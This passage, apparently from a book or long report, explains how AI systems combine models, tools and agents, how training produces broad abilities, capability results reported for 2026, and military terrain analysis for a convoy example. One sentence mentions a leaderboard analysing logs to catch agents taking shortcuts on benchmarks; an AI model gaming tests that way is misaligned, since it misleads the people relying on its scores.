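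Networks can share a design without sharing weights. Reed and colleagues point out that researchers had often used the same design for many tasks but trained separate weights for each. Nothing one of those networks learns is passed to the others.

A router is a program that reads each request and passes it to one of several models. Suppose the analyst asks whether the trucks can use the northern ford. The router might classify this as arithmetic and choose a model that correctly compares the depth on the map with the height of the trucks. But the photograph, which shows that the far bank has collapsed, went to a different model. The router made the mistake before either model started work, because it had to guess from the question alone what the answer would depend on.

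In another arrangement, one model controls the work and calls tools. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as two map references. The harness runs the tool and puts the result into the model's context window. Nothing else passes between the model and the tool. If the model requests the average slope of the track to the ford, the result may be a gentle 4% even though there is a steep drop at the water's edge. If the model copies a map reference wrongly, the tool will calculate the slope correctly but for the wrong hill.

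Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe several ways to grade tool use. The strictest counts a response as correct only if the model makes no call when none is needed, and otherwise gets every tool and every detail right. The Tool Dexterity Index awards 1 point for the best use of a tool, deducts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for overlooking a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A model that chose well nine times and overlooked a better tool once would score (9 − 0.5)/10 = 0.85. Neither measure is sure to catch the misleading slope, because asking for an average is a valid call.

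The last arrangement is a team of agents, which are models that work through a task in steps. Each agent has its own instructions and context window, and they share information by sending messages. In the valley, a terrain agent might find that the ford is passable now but that rain upstream will raise the river tonight. If its message to the planning agent leaves out the rain, the planner may schedule the crossing for tomorrow morning, after the river has risen.

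*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) sorts the errors of such teams into specification failures, misalignment between agents, and verification failures. The lost warning about the river is a case of misalignment. It would be a specification failure if the terrain agent's instructions omitted the departure time, and a verification failure if no agent checked the finished plan against the original reports.

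### Five checks for unity

An evaluator could test whether a system is one or many by looking at its overall behavior. How its parts are connected does not settle the question, because a team with a good shared notebook may act on everything any member learns, and a single network can contradict itself.

| Property | Check | Sign of failure in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Supply a fact in one place only, then ask for something elsewhere that depends on it | A photograph shows the bridge down, but the route still uses it |
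| Common memory | Supply a report, withdraw it later, then ask every part about it the next day | The threat summary drops the report, but the plan still relies on it |
| Consistent answers | Ask for the same fact through different parts | The ford is 60 cm deep in one answer and 90 cm in another |
| Transfer of learning | Train the system on one task and see whether it gets better at another than an untrained copy does | Practice at judging fords from photographs does nothing for its reading of river reports |
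| One governing goal | Change the commander's priority once and look for the effect everywhere | The planner now puts safety first, but the route finder still discards slow roads |

The consistency check should account for a model's ordinary variation. The evaluator should first ask one part the same question many times, then count a disagreement between parts only if it exceeds the variation in that part's own answers. The memory check includes a withdrawal because forgetting outdated or wrong information is part of memory, according to Burnell and colleagues. A human staff would also make mistakes on some of these checks, so a fair pass mark would be the error rate of a competent team of analysts.

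Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato's training transfers to new tasks by keeping four tasks out of the training data. They then gave several versions of a smaller Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each task. One version had already trained on all the other data, one only on similar tasks, one only on images and text, and one on nothing. In two tasks that needed no vision, swinging up a pole and assembling parts with a simulated arm, the version trained on all the other data did best, while training only on images and text either didn't help or made performance worse. Training only on images and text did help in a task about collecting apples in a simulated 3D world. In a boxing video game, the version with no earlier training seemed to beat all the others.

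The most striking gain came on a real robot arm. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, the full-sized Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on demonstrations of the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato had already been trained to stack red blocks on blue ones, so the result is good evidence of transfer between closely related tasks, but poor evidence that learning to caption photographs helps a robot stack blocks. *RoboCat* (2023), a later robot model trained in much the same way, extended the idea within robotics. It was trained on 240 tasks, adapted to 13 more, and used to generate extra training data for its next version.

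### Testing a model or a whole system

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the complete system because companies often keep the inner workings of their products secret, and the parts may not separate cleanly. Even if an evaluator could isolate the model, its score would be a poor guide to how a product performs when the model has tools. They add that the human brain is also modular, with systems that have different but interconnected functions. One system therefore doesn't have to be one undivided network. Still, not every bundle of programs is a single system, and a router with five unrelated models behind it would have to pass the checks above.

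Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems has a drawback. The same model appears more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. The effect can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI scores showed. Search tools can also change what a test measures. If a memory test asks about historical events and the system looks them up, the score measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues would decide which tools to allow for each test.

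A standard harness is another partial remedy. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks through one shared harness and analyses their logs automatically, partly to catch agents taking shortcuts. This makes models easier to compare, but a customer who uses a different harness may get different results.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of added tools. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. One example is loading an entire codebase into a huge context window because the model cannot store new memories. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another example is adding a search tool so that the model invents fewer facts. This hides the model's unreliable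 recall of what it learned in training and its lack of a lasting, updatable record of its own experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with DeepMind's approach less than it first appears. They object to substitutes that work in a short test but fail in a long job, not to modules in general. They suggest that a genuine long-term memory might itself be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in.

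For a two-day assignment the substitute may be good enough. Forty reports fit into a modern context window, and keeping a notebook doesn't count against a human analyst. A three-month posting in the valley would be a harder test. An evaluator could measure the complete system first, then take away the search tool or lengthen the assignment and measure again. The evaluator can use the first result to predict how well the system will do this week. A steep fall in the second shows which ability a tool was replacing, and so what the commander would lose if the connection to headquarters went down.

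### Levels of generality

New tools can change a system so much that an old assessment no longer applies. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and favour regular reassessment for each deployment. They describe an agent by its autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality, for which they propose five levels above zero.

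| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | none |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | none |
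| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | none |

The top two levels roughly match the usual thresholds for AGI, which are most cognitive tasks or all of them. The examples also illustrate that breadth and autonomy can vary independently, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car as less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but more autonomous. They place both Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 for generality, though they rate Claude higher on the other three qualities.

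That is partly because G.3 is so wide, covering both an early chatbot and a much later system that can handle almost half of all human cognitive domains. The convoy assignment needs at least G.3, because it combines language, calculation and judgements about people. But even a G.4 system could fail at it if reading photographs was one of the domains it had not mastered. The levels also don't measure how the parts connect, so a well-coordinated team could reach G.4 as easily as a single network.

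### The case for specialists

Some researchers think that a single system at the top of this scale is the wrong aim. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Different systems would translate, recognise images, plan and so on, while other services coordinated them and developed new ones. Together they could provide everything people expect from AGI, and Drexler treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to "general". The services could share information and present one seamless interface to the user. Drexler sees no need for a single agent that contains all the abilities and directs them towards its own goals, so a good set of services might fail the last of the five checks by design.

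Drexler argues that engineers already work this way. The designers of a self-driving car that talks to its passengers build it from separate components for vision, planning and speech, rather than by dividing up a universal mind. Separating development from use also helps, because a translation service doesn't need the ability to invent new AI, and developers can test a stable product thoroughly before release. Independently built services can also check each other. One could propose a route through the valley, and another could look for flaws in it.

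A service can have broad knowledge and still perform only a narrow task. In Drexler's example, a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics and still only translate. Drexler also accepts that linked services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and calls for more research on preventing this.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear in a similar form, as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general enough to count as AGI alone. They might work together like the staff of a company or trade with each other in a market. A definition of AGI based only on what a system can do would include such a patchwork, even if nobody had set out to build it.

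Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that human intelligence is general, and they use chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. Walking is difficult for machines but feels easy to people because evolution prepared them for it. In their view, people think of themselves as general only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

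In December 2025 Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, since one is about an idealised brain and the other about real ones. Neither claim establishes whether a machine can match the range of problems people can handle. The chess example is about skill at one task rather than the range of tasks.

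Goldfeder and colleagues' engineering argument is more serious. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem, and the risk of negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a network worse at another. Gato's results give this argument some support. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari games did so on 44. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system for folding both proteins and laundry will fold proteins less well than a system built only for proteins, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. They would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", measured by how quickly a system learns new and useful tasks.

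The theorem gives less support than it seems to, because it covers every possible problem, including those with no pattern to learn, whereas human tasks have a lot in common. For example, the depth of the river affects the choice of ford, the timetable and the places where an armed group could wait. Goldfeder and colleagues also set a broad goal, which requires a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do.

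Gato's small size may also partly explain the Atari result. Reed and colleagues limited the network to about 1.2 billion adjustable numbers so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger one to do better. Language models have since also weakened Drexler's argument that combining every function in one agent adds complexity for little benefit, because a single network can now translate reports, write code and answer medical questions.

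Transfer is the best reason to prefer one broad system. An army will rarely have records of thousands of ambushes by one particular group, so a specialist system trained only on those has little to learn from. A broad system can also use what it has learned about roads, weather and other conflicts, if the tasks are similar enough for that learning to carry over. Gato's mixed results are a reason to test for transfer rather than assume it.

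Coordinating specialists also takes effort. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same average budget for reasoning. The four kinds of team had coordination overheads of 58%, 263%, 285% and 515% relative to a single agent, and the number of exchanges rose steeply as teams grew. Overhead had no clear direct effect on performance in the statistical analysis, but the delay might matter to a commander who has ten minutes rather than two days.

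The two sides disagree less about design than their slogans suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that one network can specialise internally by sending each input to a different subset of its weights. According to Drexler, this technique can multiply a network's capacity by 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. The two sides still disagree about how much of the specialisation belongs inside one system and how much should be divided among several. Both approaches are useful in the convoy example, where a broad system can consider the river, the reports and the timetable together, and an independent one can look for faults in the plan.

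## How one generative model comes to perform many tasks

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI draw on the results of training a model to predict a very large body of data, a single process much simpler than the techniques themselves. Developers of a broad system do not write separate programs for rivers, reports and timetables and then join them inside the model.

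### Predicting the next token

Software first has to convert the data into tokens, as it did with Gato's text and images. Software can convert sound by cutting the recording into short slices and replacing each with the closest entry in a numbered list. Whatever the kind of data, the model then predicts the next token from the earlier ones.

Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that training begins with random weights. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the token that came next, then changes the weights slightly to make that token more likely in that context.

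Suppose the text is "The river rose overnight, so the ford was closed", and the model has got as far as "was". It gives "open" a probability of 60%, "closed" 25% and everything else 15%. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true word: −ln 0.25, or 1.39. A model that gave "closed" 80% would have a loss of only 0.22, while one that gave it 1% would have a loss of 4.61. Confident mistakes are therefore very expensive. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens:

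$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the earlier ones. If the model assigned probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80% to three neighbouring tokens, their losses would be 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, and the average loss for all four tokens would be 0.60.

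To predict "closed" more accurately, a model has to learn that high water blocks fords. Other knowledge helps it predict other sentences, and it has to use the same weights for all of them.

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving from Marseille to Lyon, the convoy headed | north | geography |
| Fourteen trucks with three tonnes each carried a total of | 42 | arithmetic |
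| All three reports repeat one driver's story, so count them as | one | weighing evidence |
| He left the map in the truck. She moved it while he slept. He will look for it in the | truck | knowing what another person believes |

A model could memorise the second sentence, but most of the 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another will never appear in its training data. A method of multiplying works for all of them. The saving can be measured in bits, the units Greene uses, which come from taking the logarithm to base 2. Recording the right answer takes 6 bits if the model can only narrow it down to 64 equally likely numbers, but almost none if the model can multiply.

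This is why Pachocki treats a good predictor and a good compressor as the same thing. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proves a precise version of this claim. Anyone with a next-token predictor can construct a compressor that preserves the order of its inputs, and anyone with such a compressor can construct a predictor, with almost the same error. The proof does not show that either one is intelligent. To connect compression with intelligence, Pass cites experiments, including a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which models that compressed text better also tended to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

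Training a model to predict text develops its abilities unevenly, however. Most words in a report can be predicted from grammar and common phrasing, and only a few depend on the argument, so a model can reduce its loss a good deal before it learns to reason. It also learns what people are likely to write, including their mistakes.

### What falling loss has brought

OpenAI has measured the loss of 13 of its models on its own code, which it kept out of their training, and calls the result log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) confirms that this is the same average as in the formula above. The table combines OpenAI's figures with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them, as reported in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model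 gave the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models in November 2026 | below 0.8 | above 45% | large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |

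The increase from 37% to 47% is per token, so it compounds over longer text. Over a passage of 20 tokens, the newest model in the table would typically give the true text about a hundred times the probability that GPT-3.5 would, because $e^{20 \times 0.23}$ is about 99.

Pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

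The table still shows only a correlation on one company's code, and OpenAI changed much else between these models. KIberblick also mentions Google DeepMind research in which the model with the lower perplexity was not always the better one. Loss also does not predict which skill will improve next. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

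### What the later stages add

After this first stage, called pretraining, a model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. If an analyst types "Which ford should the convoy use?", the model might produce four more questions, because questions often appear in lists in its training data. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the harness as letting it apply that knowledge.

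In instruction training, the next stage, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, often with the same loss as before. They may also ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards their preferences. According to *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), these methods turned GPT models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. In the convoy example, the model can now turn forty reports into the half-page brief the commander asked for, though it probably knows no more about rivers than it did before.

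Reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond the examples people have written. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose the model calculates the convoy's fuel needs eight times and is right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each score, which gives +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, and uses the results to adjust the model's weights. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be hard enough to be worth practising but easy enough for some attempts to succeed.

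Extended reasoning before an answer helps because the model can use what it has already written. For example, a convoy might need to cross a ford that is 60 cm deep, in a river rising by 5 cm an hour, with trucks that can manage 80 cm. The ford stays usable for four hours. The drive there takes two hours and the crossing takes one, so the convoy must leave within an hour. A model that answers at once has to work all of this out while computing its first few words. If it writes out the steps, each result is in the context window for use in the next step.

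Qureshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of puzzles with a single chain of reasoning and 74% when it explored several lines of reasoning, evaluated them and backtracked from the poor ones. The model's weights were the same in both cases. Reasoning of this kind does not reduce the loss in OpenAI's table, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes, so the table does not reflect one of the main sources of recent progress.

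Tools supply facts that the model cannot work out by reasoning. To find out how fast the river is rising, for example, it has to request this morning's gauge reading. A method called ReAct alternates reasoning with such requests. The model works out what it needs, fetches it, and reconsiders the plan using the result. In the valley, it might calculate the four-hour limit, check the gauge again, find that the river is now rising by 10 cm an hour, and conclude that the ford will close before the last truck is across.

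In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much everything after pretraining contributes to progress. Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If that holds more widely, about half of recent progress came from better pretraining and half from elsewhere. Ivanov doubts that one can assume this for the leading companies' private models.

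### Why the skills come out uneven

Each stage of training gives far more practice at some skills than at others. The internet contains an enormous amount of code and many worked mathematical problems, but much less of intelligence analysts' reasoning about which sources to distrust, because that reasoning is often unwritten or classified.

Reinforcement learning widens the gap between a model's abilities on different tasks, because it works best where answers can be checked quickly and often. A program can check a fuel calculation in a fraction of a second and repeat this for a million others. It can check a forecast of an attack on a convoy only after the convoy has gone, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether 30% was the right probability. It can never check a judgement about how the armed group would have reacted if the convoy had taken the other road. Newsroom America's *METR's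 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) draws the same contrast between coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has driven large gains, and work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

This account explains a good part of the jagged profile, but some results don't fit it well. Software is among the easiest work to check, but that evidently doesn't make every kind of code easy to learn. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models, while they completed 79% of the checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting several hours.

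Robotics has recently advanced faster than the amount of available data would suggest. Recordings of robots at work are scarce compared with text, and progress was slow for a long time. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold. General language models took the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, although they were still slow.

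Transfer between tasks is a plausible explanation for how one model comes to perform many. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed a jump in spatial reasoning when it made 3D models of a house and a car transmission. This led people to wonder whether it could control robots, and within weeks it was using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Gato's results on transfer were mixed, but these newer results are better evidence that broad training can help with a task that has little data.

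### The breadth reached by late 2026

In mathematics, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof on October 26, 2026, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, followed a day later. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

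METR measures the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes about half the time. This is the model's time horizon. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had one of about 12 hours. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. METR added longer tasks for its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). KIberblick gives the time horizon's doubling time in that update as about 3.6 months.

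Companies' own experience is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company's system could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with records of real work inside two companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Real work, including a convoy assignment, has vaguer instructions and more unresolved details than a benchmark.

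Controlling a body was once the clearest gap in what language models could do. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well they could control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the tested models in November 2026, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes.

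Controlling real robots is harder. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which models controlled a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. It still failed more often than it succeeded, which makes it too unreliable to maintain the convoy's trucks.

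### Whether models only recombine their training data

Many critics hold that a system trained to predict tokens can only rearrange what people have already written. Qureshi and colleagues, for example, argued in 2025 that such models capture surface patterns of language but lack grounding in the physical world, and that later training refines their behaviour without removing this limit. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (September 2026), a Japanese edition of their essay for MIT Technology Review, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender added that experts who examined that summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they had looked.

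That essay appeared before the October proofs, which are much harder to dismiss. A model cannot have copied a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, because no earlier proof existed. Whether the prose sounds convincing also does not matter, because Lean accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones.

The proof very likely combines known definitions and techniques, as most proofs by people do. But if recombination can settle a question that had been open for 35 years, we can't infer a useful limit on what a model can do from the fact that it recombines known material. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also give a model information that was nowhere in the original text, because a checker separates attempts that work from attempts that don't.

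Later results also count against the claim about the physical world. Qureshi and colleagues expected models without bodies to struggle with physical reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes does, and it failed 39 times with the humanoid. But it also succeeded 61 times, in rooms it had not practised in, which is more than surface patterns of language would explain.

The proofs do not show that a model thinks well about everything. Mathematics is unusual because it has exact rules and its proofs can be checked with certainty, which also makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. A model could be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging an argument in ordinary language, and in METR's November tests models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The proofs also do not test whether a model can remember last week's work, notice that a source is lying or predict what a frightened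 driver will do at a roadblock.

They also provide little evidence about reliability. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts at a proof because Lean can identify the one that works, but the commander needs a sound recommendation on the first attempt because the convoy will leave before anyone knows whether the advice was right.

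## Terrain analysis, step by step

The analyst can test some of the advice on terrain before the convoy leaves by having an engineer measure a slope or inspect a bridge. Terrain analysis is also the part of the assignment that ordinary software does best. Mapping programs have calculated slopes, views and routes for decades, so a generative model should be judged by how much it adds to them.

### What the analyst looks for

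*Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), a public US Department of the Army manual for intelligence staffs, places terrain analysis before the detailed assessment of the threat. Analysts keep updating the terrain analysis, because a flood or a demolished bridge can change their conclusions. They use a checklist called OAKOC, after the initials of its five items.

| Item | What it means | A question for the valley |
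|---|---|---|
| Observation and fields of fire | What a force can see, and what its weapons can cover from a given position | Can someone on the hilltop see the road, or hit it? |
| Avenues of approach | Paths a force can use to reach its objective | Which roads suit the trucks, and which tracks lead the armed group to those roads? |
| Key terrain | Ground that gives a marked advantage to whichever side holds it | Is there only one bridge strong enough for the trucks? |
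| Obstacles | Natural or man-made features that block, slow or divert movement | Where would a marsh or a felled tree stop the convoy? |
| Cover and concealment | Cover protects from fire, and concealment protects from view | Does the roadside offer banks that stop bullets, or only tall grass? |

The items affect one another. According to the Department of the Army, an obstacle works only if someone can watch it and fire on it, although even an undefended one can crowd vehicles together and make them easier to attack. A fallen tree on an empty road might delay the convoy by half an hour, but the same tree below a wooded ridge could be the start of an ambush.

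The answers also depend on who is moving. Dense woodland delays vehicles much more than people on foot, so the analyst needs one map of the valley for the convoy and another for the armed group. In open country, key terrain can be a dry riverbed that hides whoever is in it, rather than high ground. According to the manual, an enemy may also watch from places that the other side overlooks, such as a hospital or a place of worship that the rules of engagement protect.

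With two days, the analyst can't study every part of the valley equally closely. The manual's "box" technique suits this situation, because the analyst picks a critical area, such as a river crossing, and examines it in detail.

### What goes in and what comes out

The Department of the Army's *Geospatial Engineering* (2017), a companion manual for the engineers who prepare the maps, lists four basic kinds of data: elevation, background maps, images tied to map positions, and features such as roads and buildings. For the valley, the analyst would also want to know which areas are forest, crops or marsh, how well the soil bears weight when wet, and the weather forecast. Rain softens the ground and raises the river, and fog reduces visibility. Wind can help by drying the soil, but it can also fill the air with dust.

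The main product is an overlay, a transparent layer on top of the map, which sorts the ground into three classes. A force can move freely on unrestricted ground. Restricted ground slows it or forces detours, and vehicles may need engineers' help to cross severely restricted ground. A table then describes the effects of each OAKOC item. In the manual's example of a flat desert, people can see for 3 to 5 km, about ten times the 300 to 500 m range of small arms.

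Classifying each kind of data separately and stacking the results would give the wrong overlay. In the Department of the Army's example, vehicles might easily manage either a gentle slope or a moderately dense forest but struggle with both together.

### Slope, line of sight and route

An elevation grid divides the ground into square cells and gives each cell one height. To find the slope at a cell, a program can compare the heights of its four neighbours:

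$$\text{slope} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{z_E - z_W}{2d}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z_N - z_S}{2d}\right)^2}$$

Here $z_E$, $z_W$, $z_N$ and $z_S$ are the heights to the east, west, north and south, and $d$ is the distance between the centres of adjacent cells. In an example with cells 30 m apart, the heights are 112 m to the east, 106 m to the west, 113 m to the north and 105 m to the south. The ground rises 6 m over 60 m towards the east and 8 m over 60 m towards the north, so the slope is 10/60, or about 17%. A track straight up the hillside would be that steep, a track heading due east would climb at 10%, and a track that followed the contour would be level.

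Features much smaller than a cell don't show up in a grid like this. A riverbank that drops 2 m over 2 m of horizontal distance has a slope of 100%, far too steep for a loaded truck. But when the slope is calculated from neighbours 60 m apart, that drop adds only about 3 percentage points.

Line of sight is a comparison of angles. A driver's eyes are 102 m above sea level. A ridge 500 m ahead rises to 130 m, and beyond it, 1,000 m from the driver, is a hilltop 150 m high. Dividing each feature's height above the driver's eyes by its distance gives:

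$$\frac{130 - 102}{500} = 0.056 \qquad\qquad \frac{150 - 102}{1000} = 0.048$$

The line to the ridge is steeper than the line to the hilltop, so the ridge hides the hilltop. A line that just clears the ridge reaches 158 m by the time it is above the hilltop, so a lookout there would have to be at least 8 m off the ground to see the driver.

Army analysts call hidden ground dead space, and it changes when the observer moves. If the truck is half a kilometre farther back at the same height, the ratios of height to distance become 28/1,000 = 0.028 for the ridge and 48/1,500 = 0.032 for the hilltop, so the hilltop is now in view. A lookout lying there could watch the trucks approach until they were about 700 m short of the ridge.

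Trees 10 m tall along the ridge would raise the ridge's figure from 0.028 to 0.038 and hide the hilltop even from the more distant truck. A program that used only bare-ground heights would not account for the trees. With suitable data, a program can repeat the calculation for every cell and produce a viewshed, a map of everything visible from one point.

To find a route, the program gives each stretch of ground a difficulty score and looks for the lowest total. A common method always extends the partial route with the lowest total so far. Once the lowest-scoring route has reached the destination, no other route can beat it. In the valley, the direct route crosses 2 km of soft ground, which scores 3 per kilometre because trucks take three times as long there as on the road. The road is 4 km long and scores 1 per kilometre. The totals are 6 for the direct route and 4 for the road, so the program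 selects the road even though it is longer.

But the road crosses a bridge that may bear only 8 tonnes, and each loaded truck weighs 10. Heavy rain would turn the soft ground to mud and raise the cost of the road to 1.5 per kilometre.

| Conditions | Soft ground | Road | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, strong bridge | 6 | 4 | road |
| Dry, weak bridge | 6 | closed | soft ground |
| Heavy rain, strong bridge | closed | 6 | road |
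| Heavy rain, weak bridge | closed | closed | none |

The convoy could get through despite either problem alone, but not both. An analyst who checked the forecast and the bridge separately might miss this.

A route's total can also include danger. If 3 km of the road are visible from the hilltop and the soft ground is hidden, a penalty of 1 per exposed kilometre raises the road's total in dry weather to 7, and the soft ground becomes the better choice. With a penalty of 0.5, the road's total is 5.5 and it is still the better choice. The program will find the best route for either penalty, but it can't determine which penalty is right. That depends on who might be on the hilltop and how urgently people need the supplies.

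### What the software leaves to the analyst

The engineers' manual describes terrain products that conventional software could already make in 2017 without a generative model. They include maps of cross-country mobility, fields of fire, concealment from the air and possible helicopter landing zones, as well as simulated flights over the ground.

These programs need good data. The Department of the Army warns that incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data can mislead, and its manual for intelligence staffs calls for reconnaissance to check computer-generated mobility maps. If last year's flood moved the river, a program using an older map might send the trucks across what is now a channel, even though every step of its calculation is correct. An analyst could notice that the map is older than the flood, that a photograph shows water in place of a field, or that a villager mentions a ferry where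 the map has a bridge. Software can easily flag an old file by its date, but recognising that this file matters is harder, because the clues are in different kinds of material and make sense only to someone who knows how rivers behave.

The analyst also has to decide what data to request. In the manual, engineers request data to fill gaps in what they know about the most important ground. The route costs can help decide which gaps to fill first. In dry weather, with a strong bridge, the road is better whenever the soft ground costs more than 2 per kilometre. If the analyst is confident that the true figure is between 2.5 and 4, a soil survey can't change the choice of route, but a bridge inspection can. If only one engineer is available, the bridge should come first.

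Even some numbers from an official table need checking. A sample table in the Department of the Army's intelligence manual rates rain below 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) an hour as favourable for tracked vehicles and rain above 0.5 inches (13 mm) as unfavourable. According to a note, staff should confirm such limits with specialists, because the limits may differ from those that units use in practice. A system that copied these limits into its route calculation could also be wrong because they apply to tracked vehicles, and the convoy's trucks have wheels.

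Sometimes the analyst has to change the problem. When rain and a weak bridge close both routes, the program returns no answer. But if the trucks weigh 7 tonnes empty and carry 3 tonnes each, every truck could cross an 8-tonne bridge with a third of its load. The commander would then have to decide whether there is time for three trips, and whether the drivers can safely cross that many times.

Finally, the analyst has to explain the result. A commander with ten minutes to spare would find a short summary more helpful than an overlay that shows every ditch. The analyst could say that the road is best if the bridge can take 10 tonnes, that nobody has inspected the bridge since the flood, and that an engineer could report by noon.

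### How well models read maps

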